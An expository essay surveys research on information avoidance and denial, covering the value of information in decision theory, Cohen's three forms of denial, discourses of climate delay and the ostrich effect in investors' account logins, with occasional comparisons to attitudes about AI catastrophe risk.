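# Information avoidance and socially organized denial of overwhelming threats

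## From a known threat to action: the steps at which people stop

Information avoidance is choosing not to obtain, or not to attend to, information that a person knows is available at little or no cost. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, collects many everyday cases, such as investors who stop looking at their portfolios when the market falls and people at risk of a serious disease who turn down a free test. Groups can do something similar. The sociologist Kari Norgaard observed a Norwegian community whose members knew about climate change but kept it out of their talk and daily routines, which she called socially organized denial. Both ideas might help explain how a grave danger can be widely known and still change very little in what people do.

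The dangers range from a person's own illness to threats to everyone alive, including AI catastrophe. AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control, caused by advanced AI systems or their misuse. Informed people disagree widely about how likely it is, so someone who pays no attention to it may be avoiding the subject or may have concluded that the danger is small.

### Seven steps from evidence to action

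At least seven steps separate a piece of evidence from a protective act: exposure, attention, belief, interpretation, feeling, talk and action. Suppose a town council sends a new flood map to every house near a river. A homeowner has to receive the map (exposure) and read it (attention). She has to accept that the map is right (belief) and see that the shaded area includes her own cellar (interpretation). She has to be worried enough to keep thinking about the risk, but not so worried that she can't bear to think about it (feeling). She will probably ask her neighbours what they think (talk), and then she may buy a pump (action).

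Much of this chain comes from research on disasters. Lindell and Perry's *The Protective Action Decision Model* describes a staged process in which a warning has to reach people, hold their attention and make sense to them before they can decide how to respond. Their decision then depends on how they see the threat, the protective actions open to them, and the other parties involved, such as the authorities. So the homeowner may fully believe the map and still do nothing because she thinks pumps don't work. She lacks what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that she could carry it out.

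The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) treats talking with others as a normal part of how people respond to an alert. People usually look to others for confirmation before they act, a habit that researchers call milling, whatever the hazard and whatever technology carried the message. Milling delays action in a flash flood, but it could do more damage with a threat that takes decades to arrive, because people who are all waiting for someone else to raise the subject may wait indefinitely.

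The order of the steps is not rigid. A feeling that a person expects to have at a later step can stop her at an earlier one. For example, a homeowner who expects the map to frighten her may leave the envelope shut, and so stop at exposure. Where a person stops and why she stops are therefore separate questions.

The mechanisms that could explain inaction fall at different points along the chain.

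| Mechanism | What happens | Where people stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich effect | They look less often when they expect bad news | Exposure, attention |
| Rational ignorance, rational inattention | Learning more would cost more time or attention than they expect it to repay | Exposure, attention |
| Literal denial | They reject the fact | Belief |
| Interpretive denial | They accept the fact and give it a harmless meaning | Interpretation |
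| Motivated reasoning | The wish for a certain conclusion steers how they weigh the evidence | Belief, interpretation |
| Defensive avoidance | They lose hope of a good option and evade the decision | Feeling, then attention |
| Socially organized denial | Shared norms keep the threat out of conversation | Talk |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most hold a view privately and wrongly think that most others do not | Talk |
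| Implicatory denial | They accept the fact and its meaning but not what these demand of them | Action |
| Fatalism | They believe the outcome will be the same whatever they do | Action |

Two mechanisms can stop people at the same step but need different remedies. People may leave the council's envelope unopened because they are afraid of what is in it (the ostrich effect) or because they are too busy to read it (rational inattention). A one-page summary would help people who are busy but do little for those who are afraid.

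Outward behaviour is a poor guide here. The University of Pennsylvania's *Key Constructs*, a summary of a health-psychology model called the Precaution Adoption Process Model, lists seven stages from never having heard of a hazard to keeping up a precaution over time. People at the stage it labels "unengaged" have heard of the precaution and have not considered whether they need to do anything. Others have considered it and decided not to act, and the model gives them a stage of their own. A surveyor who counts pumps along the river will find none in either group, yet only the unengaged have skipped the thinking. (The others may have thought badly, of course.)

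### What counts as avoidance

Golman and colleagues count a person as avoiding information only if the person knows it is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free. They call this "active" information avoidance, which they then shorten to "information avoidance."

The requirement of awareness rules out simple lack of information. If the council sent the map to the wrong address, the homeowner is ignorant but is not avoiding anything. She can be aware of the map without knowing what it shows, just as a lecturer can know that the student ratings have come in without knowing whether they are good. People also avoid dwelling on news they already know. Golman and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that his bank account is empty and therefore does not log in to see the balance.

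Cost is harder to rule out as a reason for skipping a test. A patient who skips an expensive test may be saving money, sparing herself the result, or both, and she can use the price as an excuse, even to herself. The clearest evidence comes from people who give something up in order not to know. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up a $10 payment to avoid the result for HSV-1, and 16 percent did so for HSV-2, which most participants regarded as more serious. Saving money cannot explain these choices, because avoiding the result left people $10 worse off.

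The evidence is less clear outside the laboratory. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV and found that 18 percent of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Of these, 23 percent said they were afraid to hear it. If these answers are taken at face value, fear kept about 4 percent of everyone tested from returning, and attributing every uncollected result to fear would overstate its role roughly fourfold. The true share could well be higher, since not everyone will admit to being afraid, or know it.

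People can also avoid information without doing anything visible. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* distinguishes refusing an appointment where a diagnosis is likely to come up from not asking a question that might bring an unwelcome answer. Not asking is hard to identify as avoidance without some insight into the person's motives. Clinicians sometimes mistake avoidance for denial or a failure to cope when it is a way of coping.

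Learning about a threat, for instance by reading a flood report, always takes some attention away from other things. Golman and colleagues therefore exclude rational inattention, the efficient rationing of limited attention, from their definition of information avoidance. This seems right in principle, but it makes the definition hard to apply to any threat that takes weeks of study to understand. Someone who ignores such a threat meets the definition only if they would still ignore it when learning about it took no effort, and usually nobody has tested this.

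### Deliberate ignorance and motivated reasoning

Deliberate ignorance is the conscious choice not to know, whatever the motive. Golman and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a union leader who chooses not to poll the members on whether they would accept management's first offer. As long as he doesn't know how little they would settle for, he can bargain harder for them. His choice also meets both conditions for information avoidance, so the two categories overlap. They differ when information costs money. A homeowner who would gladly read a private flood survey for free, but decides it isn't worth the fee, has deliberately chosen ignorance without avoiding information.

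Motivated reasoning begins once a person has the evidence. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. The term now usually refers to the second. On Kunda's account, people with this goal search memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion they want, and use them to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that the search is one-sided. A student who wants to believe that she will do well, for example, remembers more of her past successes than of her failures. But if people lack the material for a respectable case, or the opposing arguments are strong, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

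An experiment by Babcock and colleagues shows motivated reasoning without information avoidance. Golman and colleagues count it among the strongest demonstrations of such bias. Pairs of negotiators all read the same legal case file and predicted how the judge would rule, and the researchers paid them all for accuracy. The only difference was that some learned whether they would act for the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the file, and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew their side in advance made far more biased predictions and more often failed to settle, which was costly.

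Golman and colleagues use "information avoidance" broadly enough to include biased interpretation and even convenient forgetting. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning mostly leaves out studies of which information people choose to see. It is more useful to separate the two, using avoidance for exposure and attention and motivated reasoning for interpretation and belief, because they require different evidence. An unopened envelope and some evidence that cost was not the reason are enough to show avoidance. Showing motivated reasoning requires establishing that the same person, given the same evidence but a different wish, would have reached a different conclusion, which is hard to do outside an experiment. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that people's prior beliefs could explain all the supposed demonstrations up to then, by making the flattering conclusions seem plausible.

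### Why avoidance is a puzzle for decision theory

In standard decision theory, information has value only because it can improve a choice. At worst it is useless, and a person can ignore it without being worse off. A person who avoids information therefore gives up a chance to make a better choice.

A person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a threat is real. If it is real and she has no protection, she loses 100. Protection costs 30 and prevents the whole loss. She can protect herself, do nothing, or first find out, for free and with certainty, whether the threat is real.

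| | Threat real (20%) | Threat not real (80%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Find out, then choose | 30 | 0 | 6 |

Without the information, her best choice is to do nothing, and her expected loss is 20. With it, her expected loss falls to 6, so the information is worth 14. The gain comes entirely from the one case in five in which the news is bad. She then pays 30 instead of losing 100, which saves her 70, and a fifth of 70 is 14. Meteorologists value forecasts in the same way. In the notation of CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, a user who faces a loss L with probability P and can protect against it at cost C has an expected expense of min(C, P × L) without a forecast and P × C with a perfect one.

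Real evidence is less reliable than that. Suppose the source detects 80 percent of real threats and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where there is no threat. If she protects herself whenever it gives an alarm, she pays 30 in 24 percent of all cases and loses 100 in the 4 percent where the source misses a threat. Her expected loss is 11.2, so the source is still worth 8.8. A much worse source can be worth nothing. If it detects half of real threats and gives a false alarm in 40 percent of the cases without one, an alarm raises her estimate of the probability of a threat only from 20 to about 24 percent. Protection is worthwhile only when that probability is above 30 percent, so she would do nothing whether or not the source gave an alarm.

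The value of information also depends on how likely she already thinks the threat is. Perfect information is worth most, 21, to someone who puts the probability at 30 percent, because she sees protecting herself and doing nothing as equally good. At 1 percent it is worth 0.7, and at 95 percent 1.5. People who are nearly certain either way expect to gain little from looking further. If no protection exists, the value is zero at every probability, because nothing she could learn would change what she does.

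The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note of 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Write f(j, k) for the expected utility of act j given finding k, multiplied by the probability of that finding. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each finding and then add up over the findings. Someone who does not look has to pick a single act to cover them all. The proof compares the two sums:

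Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is never smaller than the right, because a person who looks can still choose the same act whatever they find. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every possible finding. Frank Ramsey had reached an equivalent result in a note he left unpublished, and Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

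One might object that the theorem covers only new observations, not evidence a person already has but doesn't think about. Good answered that consulting one's own records is itself an observation. If doing so takes almost no effort, the theorem implies that it is worth doing. The theorem therefore applies to attention as well as exposure, such as looking at a map already in a drawer as well as one that arrives in the post.

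To explain avoidance, we have to drop one of the proof's assumptions. Looking may take effort, as in rational inattention. Other people may respond to what one knows, which is why the union leader does better without a poll. Or knowing may matter to the person in itself, apart from anything she does with it. In the proof, utility depends only on what she does and how the world turns out, so dread is left out. If she counts dread as a loss, bad news may hurt her by more than the 14 that the information would save.

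## Denying the fact, its meaning or its implications

A homeowner who opens the envelope and reads the flood map can still avoid acting on it. She might say that the map is wrong, that the shading only marks where the ground gets damp, or that floods are the council's business. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) sorted people's reactions to much worse news, such as torture and massacre, by whether they reject the fact, its meaning or its implications. Stanley Cohen, a sociologist, grew up in Johannesburg under apartheid and later lived in Israel for eighteen years, and many of his cases come from those two places.

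### Cohen's three forms

One of Cohen's cases contains all three forms of denial. In 1990 he and Daphna Golan, research director of the Israeli human rights organization B'Tselem, began studying allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. They concluded that violent and illegal methods were routine. According to Cohen, the response from officials and mainstream opinion was that this did not happen, that the organization was biased or gullible, that something did happen but it was not torture, and that it was morally justified anyway.

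Literal denial is the claim that an event did not happen. People who make this claim accept at most that someone has alleged the event. Records, witnesses and medical evidence can overcome literal denial, but only if people trust the source, so deniers benefit from discrediting the source as well. Even very good evidence may fail when a state has a stake in the matter. Cohen's example is the killing of nearly 1.25 million Armenians between 1915 and 1917. Official records and survivors' accounts document the killings thoroughly, yet successive Turkish governments denied for eighty years that there had been any deliberate killings.

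In interpretive denial, people accept that something happened but call it something else. Torture becomes "moderate physical pressure" and forced expulsion becomes "transfer of population". A definition that both sides accept, together with details that clearly fit it, could help counter this. More evidence that the event took place won't help, because nobody disputes that. In 1995 a Palestinian detainee, Abed al-Samad Harizat, died after interrogators shook him violently by his shirt collar. That is hard to describe as moderate pressure, but the High Court refused to outlaw the practice. The next day, Cohen heard two bus passengers casually arguing over what the lawyers meant by "shaking".

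In implicatory denial, people accept both the fact and its usual meaning but reject the idea that it requires them to feel or do anything. Cohen's everyday example is a passenger who watches a mugging on the underground and thinks that someone else will deal with it. Evidence can counter only some of the excuses people give. An example of someone who did help might refute "There's nothing I can do", which is a factual claim, but "It's got nothing to do with me" is a claim about responsibility, and answering it takes a moral argument.

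### The debt to Sykes and Matza

Cohen took part of this approach from research on juvenile delinquency. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly share the values of the people who condemn them, but have learned excuses that let them break the rules on particular occasions. Sykes and Matza listed five: denying responsibility ("I couldn't help it"), denying the injury ("nobody got hurt"), denying the victim ("he had it coming"), condemning the condemners, and appealing to higher loyalties, such as loyalty to friends.

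The replies to the torture report fit this list quite well. Calling B'Tselem biased condemns the condemners, and calling torture something milder plays down the injury. The excuses also suggest that the people making them still partly accept the norm against torture, since people who saw nothing wrong with it would hardly need another word for it.

Cohen extended the idea from offenders to onlookers, where the case for it is weaker. A boy who steals a car has broken a rule that almost everyone accepts, including, on this theory, the boy himself. But someone who reads about a famine and gives nothing has broken a rule only if she was obliged to donate, and thoughtful people disagree about that.

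### When the same sentence is correct

The three forms are easy to find in statements about climate change and AI. The climate statements below come from a questionnaire given to 348 Turkish students for *Social and Ecological Dominance Orientations, Climate Change Denial, and Pro-Environmental Behaviour* (Kıral Uçar, Kaynak Malatyalı and Kaynak, 2025). The AI statements come from *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026), a study of 13 people that is useful here only for examples of wording.

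| Form | Climate statement | AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "There is no scientific consensus that climate change is occurring" | "I do not think AI poses any real threat to humanity" |
| Interpretive | "I believe that climate change won't be as severe as expected in the future" | "Concerns about AI arise mostly from misunderstandings of the technology" |
| Implicatory | "My personal influence on climate change is negligible" | "Why expend the effort?" |

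The AI statements fit Cohen's categories less neatly. The atrocities he studied had already happened, so there was a fact to deny. AI catastrophe is a forecast, and a person who rejects it is rejecting an estimate of its probability. The literal and interpretive forms are also harder to tell apart, because blaming the concerns on misunderstandings could be a way of saying that there is no threat.

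Wording alone does not make any of these sentences denial. "My personal influence on climate change is negligible" is correct when a schoolteacher says it about her own emissions, but false when the head of an oil company says it about his decisions. How the speaker reached the belief also matters. The teacher may have worked it out, or she may have seized on it to evade a friend's request that she stop flying. In the second case her reasoning was motivated, even though she is right. A false belief is not enough to show denial either, because people can be honestly wrong, for instance after carefully weighing poor evidence.

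Cohen accepts much of this. He writes that governments and individuals often deny things truthfully and in good faith, and that trying to stop a mugging might be quite stupid. He also points out the paradox that calling a person's "I didn't know" a denial assumes that she did know. Strictly speaking, he says, the word is legitimate only when she did. His own three forms of denial are much broader because they include honest ignorance, which makes them more useful for classifying statements than for diagnosing the people who make them.

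### Attempts to measure denial

Wullenkord and Reese built the Climate Self-Protection Scale to measure interpretive and implicatory denial. People rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Two of the five subscales measure interpretive denial, one covering the belief that climate change will not be severe for oneself and the other the belief that it will not be severe for the world. The other three measure implicatory denial through rationalization of one's own involvement, avoidance (for example, trying to think of something else when worried) and denial of guilt. The scale does not measure literal denial, which needs a separate questionnaire.

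If Cohen's forms are distinct, answers to statements of the same form should group together. The evidence is mixed. In Wullenkord's (2021) doctoral dissertation, a first German sample showed little sign of this grouping. In a second, of 443 people, a model with interpretive and implicatory groups fitted acceptably, but avoidance was only weakly related to the rest of its group, and a model without the groups fitted slightly better. Among the Turkish students, literal denial correlated at 0.66 with the belief that the global effects will be mild, while the two interpretive subscales correlated with each other at only 0.61. So people who reject the fact and people who play it down overlap a good deal.

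The link to behaviour is modest. In the first German sample, age, gender, income and politics together explained 17 percent of the variation in self-reported environmental behaviour, and the five subscales explained another 8 percentage points. In the second, the correlation between overall self-protection and behaviour was −0.36. Neither study found a clear link with willingness to donate to an environmental organization. Avoidance was the only subscale that clearly predicted behaviour on its own in the first German sample, but among the Turkish students it was rationalization, so neither result supports firm conclusions.

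The surveys also don't establish whether fear causes the denial. Anxious people scored lower on most forms of it but higher on avoidance. Denial might have reduced the others' anxiety, or they might never have been anxious, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Political conviction is a rival explanation. In a later article, Wullenkord found that people with right-wing convictions scored higher on every form, especially literal and interpretive denial. They may be protecting their social position, as Wullenkord suggests, or they may just distrust the people who tell them about the threat.

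For AI, Meier and colleagues' study is a much weaker instrument. They picked 13 people by convenience and had them rate eight statements from 1 to 10. Each participant then read one of three invented scenarios, about a discriminatory algorithm, a data scandal or a blackout, and rated the statements again. Mean agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33. But all the scenarios were alarming and there was no control group, so the drop could simply show that people who have just read something alarming give gloomier answers. (The researchers also report medians of 4.5, which 13 whole-number ratings can't produce, so one person's answers are probably missing.)

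Before reading anything, the participants rated privacy risks 7.92 on average and stricter regulation 8.25, so they did not start out as deniers. Meier and colleagues had expected denial but found what they call reluctant acceptance, in which people saw the risks but felt unable to do anything about them. That resembles implicatory denial, although none of the scenarios was about AI catastrophe. The study can't show how common any of these attitudes is.

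### Discourses of delay

Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, collected arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They drafted a list from their own expertise, then refined it with testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media reports from four countries. They identified twelve "discourses" and grouped them by the question to which each is a negative answer.

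| Question | Strategy | Discourses |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Individualism; whataboutism; the free rider excuse |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | Technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism; all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots |
| Is it desirable, given the costs? | Emphasize the downsides | Appeal to social justice; appeal to well-being; policy perfectionism |
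| Is it still possible? | Surrender | Change is impossible; doomism |

Cohen would class most of these arguments as implicatory denial. They include fatalism, under the label "surrender". In one example of whataboutism, a car manufacturer's board member wants any carbon price to include agriculture, while the Irish Farmers' Association tells people to start with their cars. Evidence can settle some of the arguments. For instance, a British minister claimed that an aviation tax would hit hard-working families, but Lamb and colleagues answer that few green taxes on consumption are more progressive.

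Lamb and colleagues grant that many other arguments contain partial truths and may be made in good faith, which makes them harder to dismiss. They count an argument as delay when it misrepresents the issue, creates conflict instead of consensus, or implies that action is impossible. Only misrepresentation is clearly a fault, because a sound objection to a bad policy may also create conflict, and some targets are out of reach.

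Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, put 48 statements based on the twelve discourses to a representative sample of 1,580 Americans and found that beliefs consistent with most of these discourses are widespread. Agreeing with a survey statement does not necessarily mean accepting the discourse it is based on. Someone who agrees that other countries emit more than her own may only be reporting the figures.

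### Whether implicatory denial is denial at all

Cohen concedes that knowledge is not at issue in implicatory denial, and that the term is broad enough to cover very different states of mind. Suppose that three neighbours all accept the flood map and none of them buys a pump. Anna agrees that she ought to buy one but keeps putting it off, which philosophers call weakness of will. Ben is spending the money on his daughter's operation, which is probably the right priority. Carl says that flood protection is up to the authorities, and he is the only one of the three who rejects the demand itself.

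One epigraph in Cohen's book comes from the Chinese philosopher Wang Yang-ming: "To know and not to act is not to know." Taken literally, this would mean that Anna fails to act because she doesn't know, and that weakness of will is impossible. That is hard to believe when she lies awake thinking about her cellar.

The Climate Self-Protection Scale has the same problem. One statement in its guilt subscale reads, "I have a guilty conscience because I know that I should behave more sustainably." Someone like Anna would agree and score low on denial. Someone like Ben would disagree and score high, but so would a person who already lives sustainably and has nothing to feel guilty about. That may be why denial of guilt was almost unrelated to behaviour in the second German sample (a correlation of −0.03).

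A defender of the term can reply that Carl does reject a claim about what he owes, and that he can be wrong to reject it. Many excuses also depend on factual claims that one can check. Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in Norway* recounts that Norgaard often heard "Norway is a little land", meaning that its emissions hardly matter. Norway's share of global emissions is small, but any group of five million people could say the same, and such groups together produce all of the world's emissions.

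Cohen himself suggests a narrower test, which counts an excuse as a rationalization only when people know what can and should be done, have the means to do it and run no risk. Ben would not be rationalizing under this test, because he lacks the means. But the test still depends on a moral judgement about what people should do, which the accuser has to defend.

### What the label takes for granted

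Cohen defines implicatory denial as rejecting the implications that "conventionally follow" from a fact. There is a firm convention about how to respond to torture, but hardly any about what a schoolteacher should do if she thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Describing her inaction as denial assumes that she owes some action. If she instead put the chance near zero, calling her a literal denier would assume that the threat is real.

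Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, made a similar complaint about the discourses of delay, stressing that the context of an argument matters. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, agree, because worries about social justice can either improve a climate policy or help a fossil fuel company block it. They propose judging intent, chiefly from a speaker's interests, behaviour and track record, and warn against using the "delay" label to stifle legitimate debate.

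This helps separate sincere from insincere speakers, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Lamb and Mattila acknowledge that their focus on intent presupposes that someone is spreading misinformation. One of their questions is whether a speaker leaves any doubt about the need for ambitious climate action, and an honest sceptic would have to answer yes.

The label of delay can also apply to the people who use it. In *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Stern (2020) argues that advocates of climate action can delay it too, for example by insisting on transformational change and nothing less. In *Scientists Dissect The Tactics Of Climate Delayers*, the journalist Jeff McMahon reports asking Mattioli, one of the creators of the typology, whether activists who call individual action pointless are also engaged in delay. Mattioli said that they are. So both telling individuals to act and telling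 them not to bother can count as delay. These judgments are consistent if the fault is ruling out everything else, but then almost any firm view about policy could be called delay.

A more neutral name would avoid some of this. *The climate change skepticism questionnaire* covers similar topics with 12 items on whether the climate is changing, what causes it, how bad the effects will be and whether responses will work. It uses "skepticism" for both doubt and denial. By contrast, a survey of 1,038 people in Poland and Britain is titled *Delay Means Death*, which expresses a judgment before readers see the results. Researchers can at least justify the word "denial" for climate change by pointing to measured warming. To call someone a denier of AI risk, they would need to show both that the risk is serious and that the person dismissed it for some reason other than the evidence.

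## The ostrich effect: who looks away from bad news, and when

Login records are better evidence of avoidance than what people say. They show which days people checked their online accounts, and market prices show whether the news on a given day was likely to be good or bad. So most field research on the ostrich effect has studied investors and bank customers.

### From asset returns to account logins

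Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, trace the term "ostrich effect" to a 2006 article by Galai and Sade. Galai and Sade found that investors earned less on assets that were hard to sell than on equally risky assets that were easy to sell. One would expect the reverse, since investors should want compensation for not being able to sell quickly. They proposed that owners of hard-to-sell assets hear less about losses, and that people will pay for this "bliss of ignorance". The evidence is indirect, because returns don't show whether investors looked at how their assets were doing.

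Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, applied the term to investors' decisions about whether to look at their accounts. An investor in their model hears about the market's performance incidentally, for instance on the evening news, and then decides whether to check her own account. If the market is down, her holdings have probably lost value too, but she can't be sure until she looks. Karlsson and colleagues assume that definite bad news hurts her more than suspected bad news, so she should look less often after a fall than after a rise. Someone who wanted the information only for trading would not have this reason to avoid looking, and might look most after large moves in either direction.

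They tested this on daily totals from two sources. The Swedish pension authority supplied logins from January 2002 to October 2004, and Karlsson and colleagues subtracted the occasions on which people changed their investments. That left 9,761 look-ups on an average day. When the Swedish index stood 1 percent higher relative to its average over the previous four days, there were 120 to 140 more look-ups, an increase of just over 1 percent. The American fund company Vanguard supplied totals for January 2006 to June 2008, averaging about 417,000 logins a day, and there the same 1 percent went with 18,000 to 23,000 more. (Karlsson and colleagues call this 5–6 percent, although the lower figure works out at about 4.)

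Karlsson and colleagues report that people looked less in flat or falling markets than in rising ones. They had also expected people to look more in a flat market than in a sharply falling one, but they report mixed support for this.

One rival explanation is that people log in because they want to buy, and their buying pushes prices up. The Swedish data count against this. Look-ups correlated with the index at 0.35 when the number of trades was held constant, while trades correlated with the index at only 0.04 when look-ups were held constant. Another explanation is that newspapers write more about rising markets. Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but they didn't measure it.

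### Which investors look away

In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) measured press coverage and tracked individual investors. They drew a sample of 100,000 from 1,168,309 Vanguard retirement accounts, choosing only those whose owners received no quarterly statements by post, so that logins gave a fuller record of their attention. Over 2007 and 2008, the median owner logged in on 36 days and traded on one. Logins were 9.5 percent lower on the day after a fall in the Dow Jones index of American shares. Each extra front-page story about the stock market was associated with about 4 percent more logins. The drop after a fall was still about 8 percent after controlling for press coverage, expected volatility and the market's path over the previous month.

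The effect was stronger among men, older investors and those with larger balances. A market fall lowered the chance of a login by about 2 percentage points for a 45-year-old and 3.5 points for a 65-year-old, who presumably has more reason to worry about a pension. Investors who looked away from falls in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, with a correlation of 0.39.

Only 11 percent of the investors in the sample clearly looked less after falls. Sicherman and colleagues estimated the pattern separately for each of the 100,000 accounts, and it was statistically clear in only 13,862, mostly because people logged in too seldom. Of these, 10,962 (79 percent) looked less after falls and 2,900 (21 percent) looked more. At the significance level they used, chance alone would produce over 2,000 false results in each direction, so even the 21 percent may be too high. The number who looked less is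 far too large to put down to chance.

Savers who owned no shares did not stay away after the stock market fell. A fall isn't bad news for them, but they might still have stayed away if investors do so for some unemotional reason, such as having less to do. Among the 1,707 of these savers with a statistically clear pattern, 67 percent logged in more after a fall. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that they may have enjoyed doing better than shareholders. That may read too much into the result, because chance would produce about that many clear patterns in a group of this size. It is safer to conclude that the ostrich effect disappears among people whom the fall doesn't hurt.

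### Paydays and overdrafts

Retirement savers rarely need to act on what they see in their accounts, whereas people who are about to run out of money do need to act, and checking could help them avoid a fee. The theory of rational inattention assumes that people direct their attention where it most improves their decisions. If that were so, they should look more often as their balance approached zero.

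In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) examined a financial-management app's records of daily logins, income, spending, balances and credit limits. Paydays move when they fall on a weekend or a holiday, and the researchers used these shifts to show that being paid makes people considerably more likely to log in. This result alone fits either theory, because someone who has just been paid may enjoy seeing the money but may also need to pay her rent.

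The change in attention around a zero balance is harder to explain by how useful checking is. In the published version of *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel report that attention drops abruptly when a balance turns negative and falls further as the overdraft grows. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) note in *Attention Utility* that the app's Icelandic users could have avoided substantial penalty payments by checking more often.

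In a 2018 draft of *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel argued that rational theories of inattention can't explain their findings. They repeated this in the World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect' and how does it affect your personal finances?* (2018), where they called inattention "selective rather than rational". But in the abstract of the published article, they say only that they explore a number of explanations. That caution seems justified, because a person deep in overdraft may have no money left to allocate and may already know roughly what the screen would show.

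### Looking again at what one already knows

That second possibility raises the question of whether people avoid learning bad news or just avoid looking at it. Suppose an investor sees on a website that the share she bought on Monday has fallen 4 percent. She can work out her loss without logging in, so if she still stays away from her account, she isn't doing it to avoid finding out about the loss.

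Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues looked for this behaviour among customers of Barclays Stockbroking, a British trading platform, between April 2012 and March 2016. They studied the five trading days after an investor bought a share, excluding cases in which the investor traded again during that time, which left 69,100 accounts. Investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if the new share had gained value since the previous day, on a base of about 45 percent. The difference shrank to 1.5 points when the researchers controlled for the investor's other shares, the FTSE 100 index of British shares and several personal characteristics, and was still 1 point when they compared each investor only with herself.

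Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues argue that investors must already have known how the share was doing, since otherwise their logins could not have depended on it. This seems right, but an investor who knew her share had risen could have logged in to consider selling it and then decided not to. Days when the market is closed are therefore a better test, because someone who logs in on Saturday and again on Sunday can't learn a new price or complete a trade. Even so, people were about 1 percentage point more likely to log in again if their newest share had gained before the market closed. Sicherman and colleagues had similarly found, over 92 weekends, that more people logged in on both days if the market had risen in the week before.

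Three online experiments by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also suggest an ostrich effect. In the first, the researchers asked investors to name their most valuable shareholding, then emailed them its performance over six months and offered them money to answer further questions about it. People whose share had gained value were 20.8 percent more likely to accept than people whose share had lost value. In the second, doubling the payment had less effect than whether the share had gained or lost value. In the third, offering extra information about the share had little effect. However, the researchers could not assign the gains and losses, so people with losing shares may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoyed talking about their investments.

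Golman and colleagues' man with the empty bank account behaves like these investors, so telling him his balance more clearly wouldn't help. At Barclays, looking away from one loss also led investors to neglect their other shares. Those with a loss on their newest share traded less in the rest of their portfolio, and the drop in logins accounted for nearly all of the difference.

### The meerkat effect

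Gherzi and colleagues tried to link the ostrich effect to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, but did not find the effect in most of their tests. Their 617 British investors logged in more after the market rose and also after it fell. They compared the investors to meerkats, which raise their heads to look around whenever something happens. The more neurotic investors increased their logins more steeply as losses grew, the opposite of what we would expect if anxiety simply made people look away.

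This sample was unusual. Gherzi and colleagues invited 19,251 clients of Barclays Wealth Management to take a survey, and 617, about 3 percent, completed it. These 617 investors logged in on 37 percent of trading days. On the same rough measure, the daily rate was about 2 percent at Vanguard and 0.2 percent in the Swedish pension system. Gherzi and colleagues suggest that their investors were trading over shorter periods and preferred to get bad news over with, whereas people saving for a pension could wait.

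Part of the disagreement comes from the statistical models. Sicherman and colleagues allowed logins to drop abruptly as soon as the market's return turned negative, and then to change with the size of the fall. Gherzi and colleagues' model has no such abrupt drop, so logins can only rise or fall with the size of a loss, starting from their level on a day with no change. The table shows the daily logins implied by each set of estimates, relative to a day when the index did not move.

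| Change in the index | American savers (Sicherman and colleagues) | British investors (Gherzi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | +2.5% | +5.9% |
| Down 1% | −3.9% | +2.2% |
| Down 3% | about 0 | +6.8% |
| Down 5% | +3.5% | +11.7% |

The two groups behaved more alike than the animal names suggest. In both, people looked more as a fall got worse, and at a similar rate. The American savers also looked less as soon as the market turned down, and only a fall of about 3 percent cancelled this out. Falls that large are rare, and most of those in the American data date from the financial crisis of late 2008. The British investors also looked more after a 1 percent rise than after a 1 percent fall. So they are ostriches if the test is whether people look less after bad news than after equally good news, but not if the test is whether they look less after bad news than on an uneventful day.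 Duane Seppi, one of the researchers behind the original effect, suggested to Gherzi and colleagues that a general curiosity about large moves might be hiding an ostrich effect.

The model can't explain the whole difference, because a plain scatter plot of the British data shows logins rising as returns move away from zero in either direction. Gherzi and colleagues matched logins to the same day's return, whereas Sicherman and colleagues used the previous day's, so the British figures may partly reflect people watching a turbulent market as it moved. But weekend logins also rose after both good and bad Fridays. However, when Gherzi and colleagues averaged returns over five days and excluded logins that led to trades, their investors looked less as the market fell.

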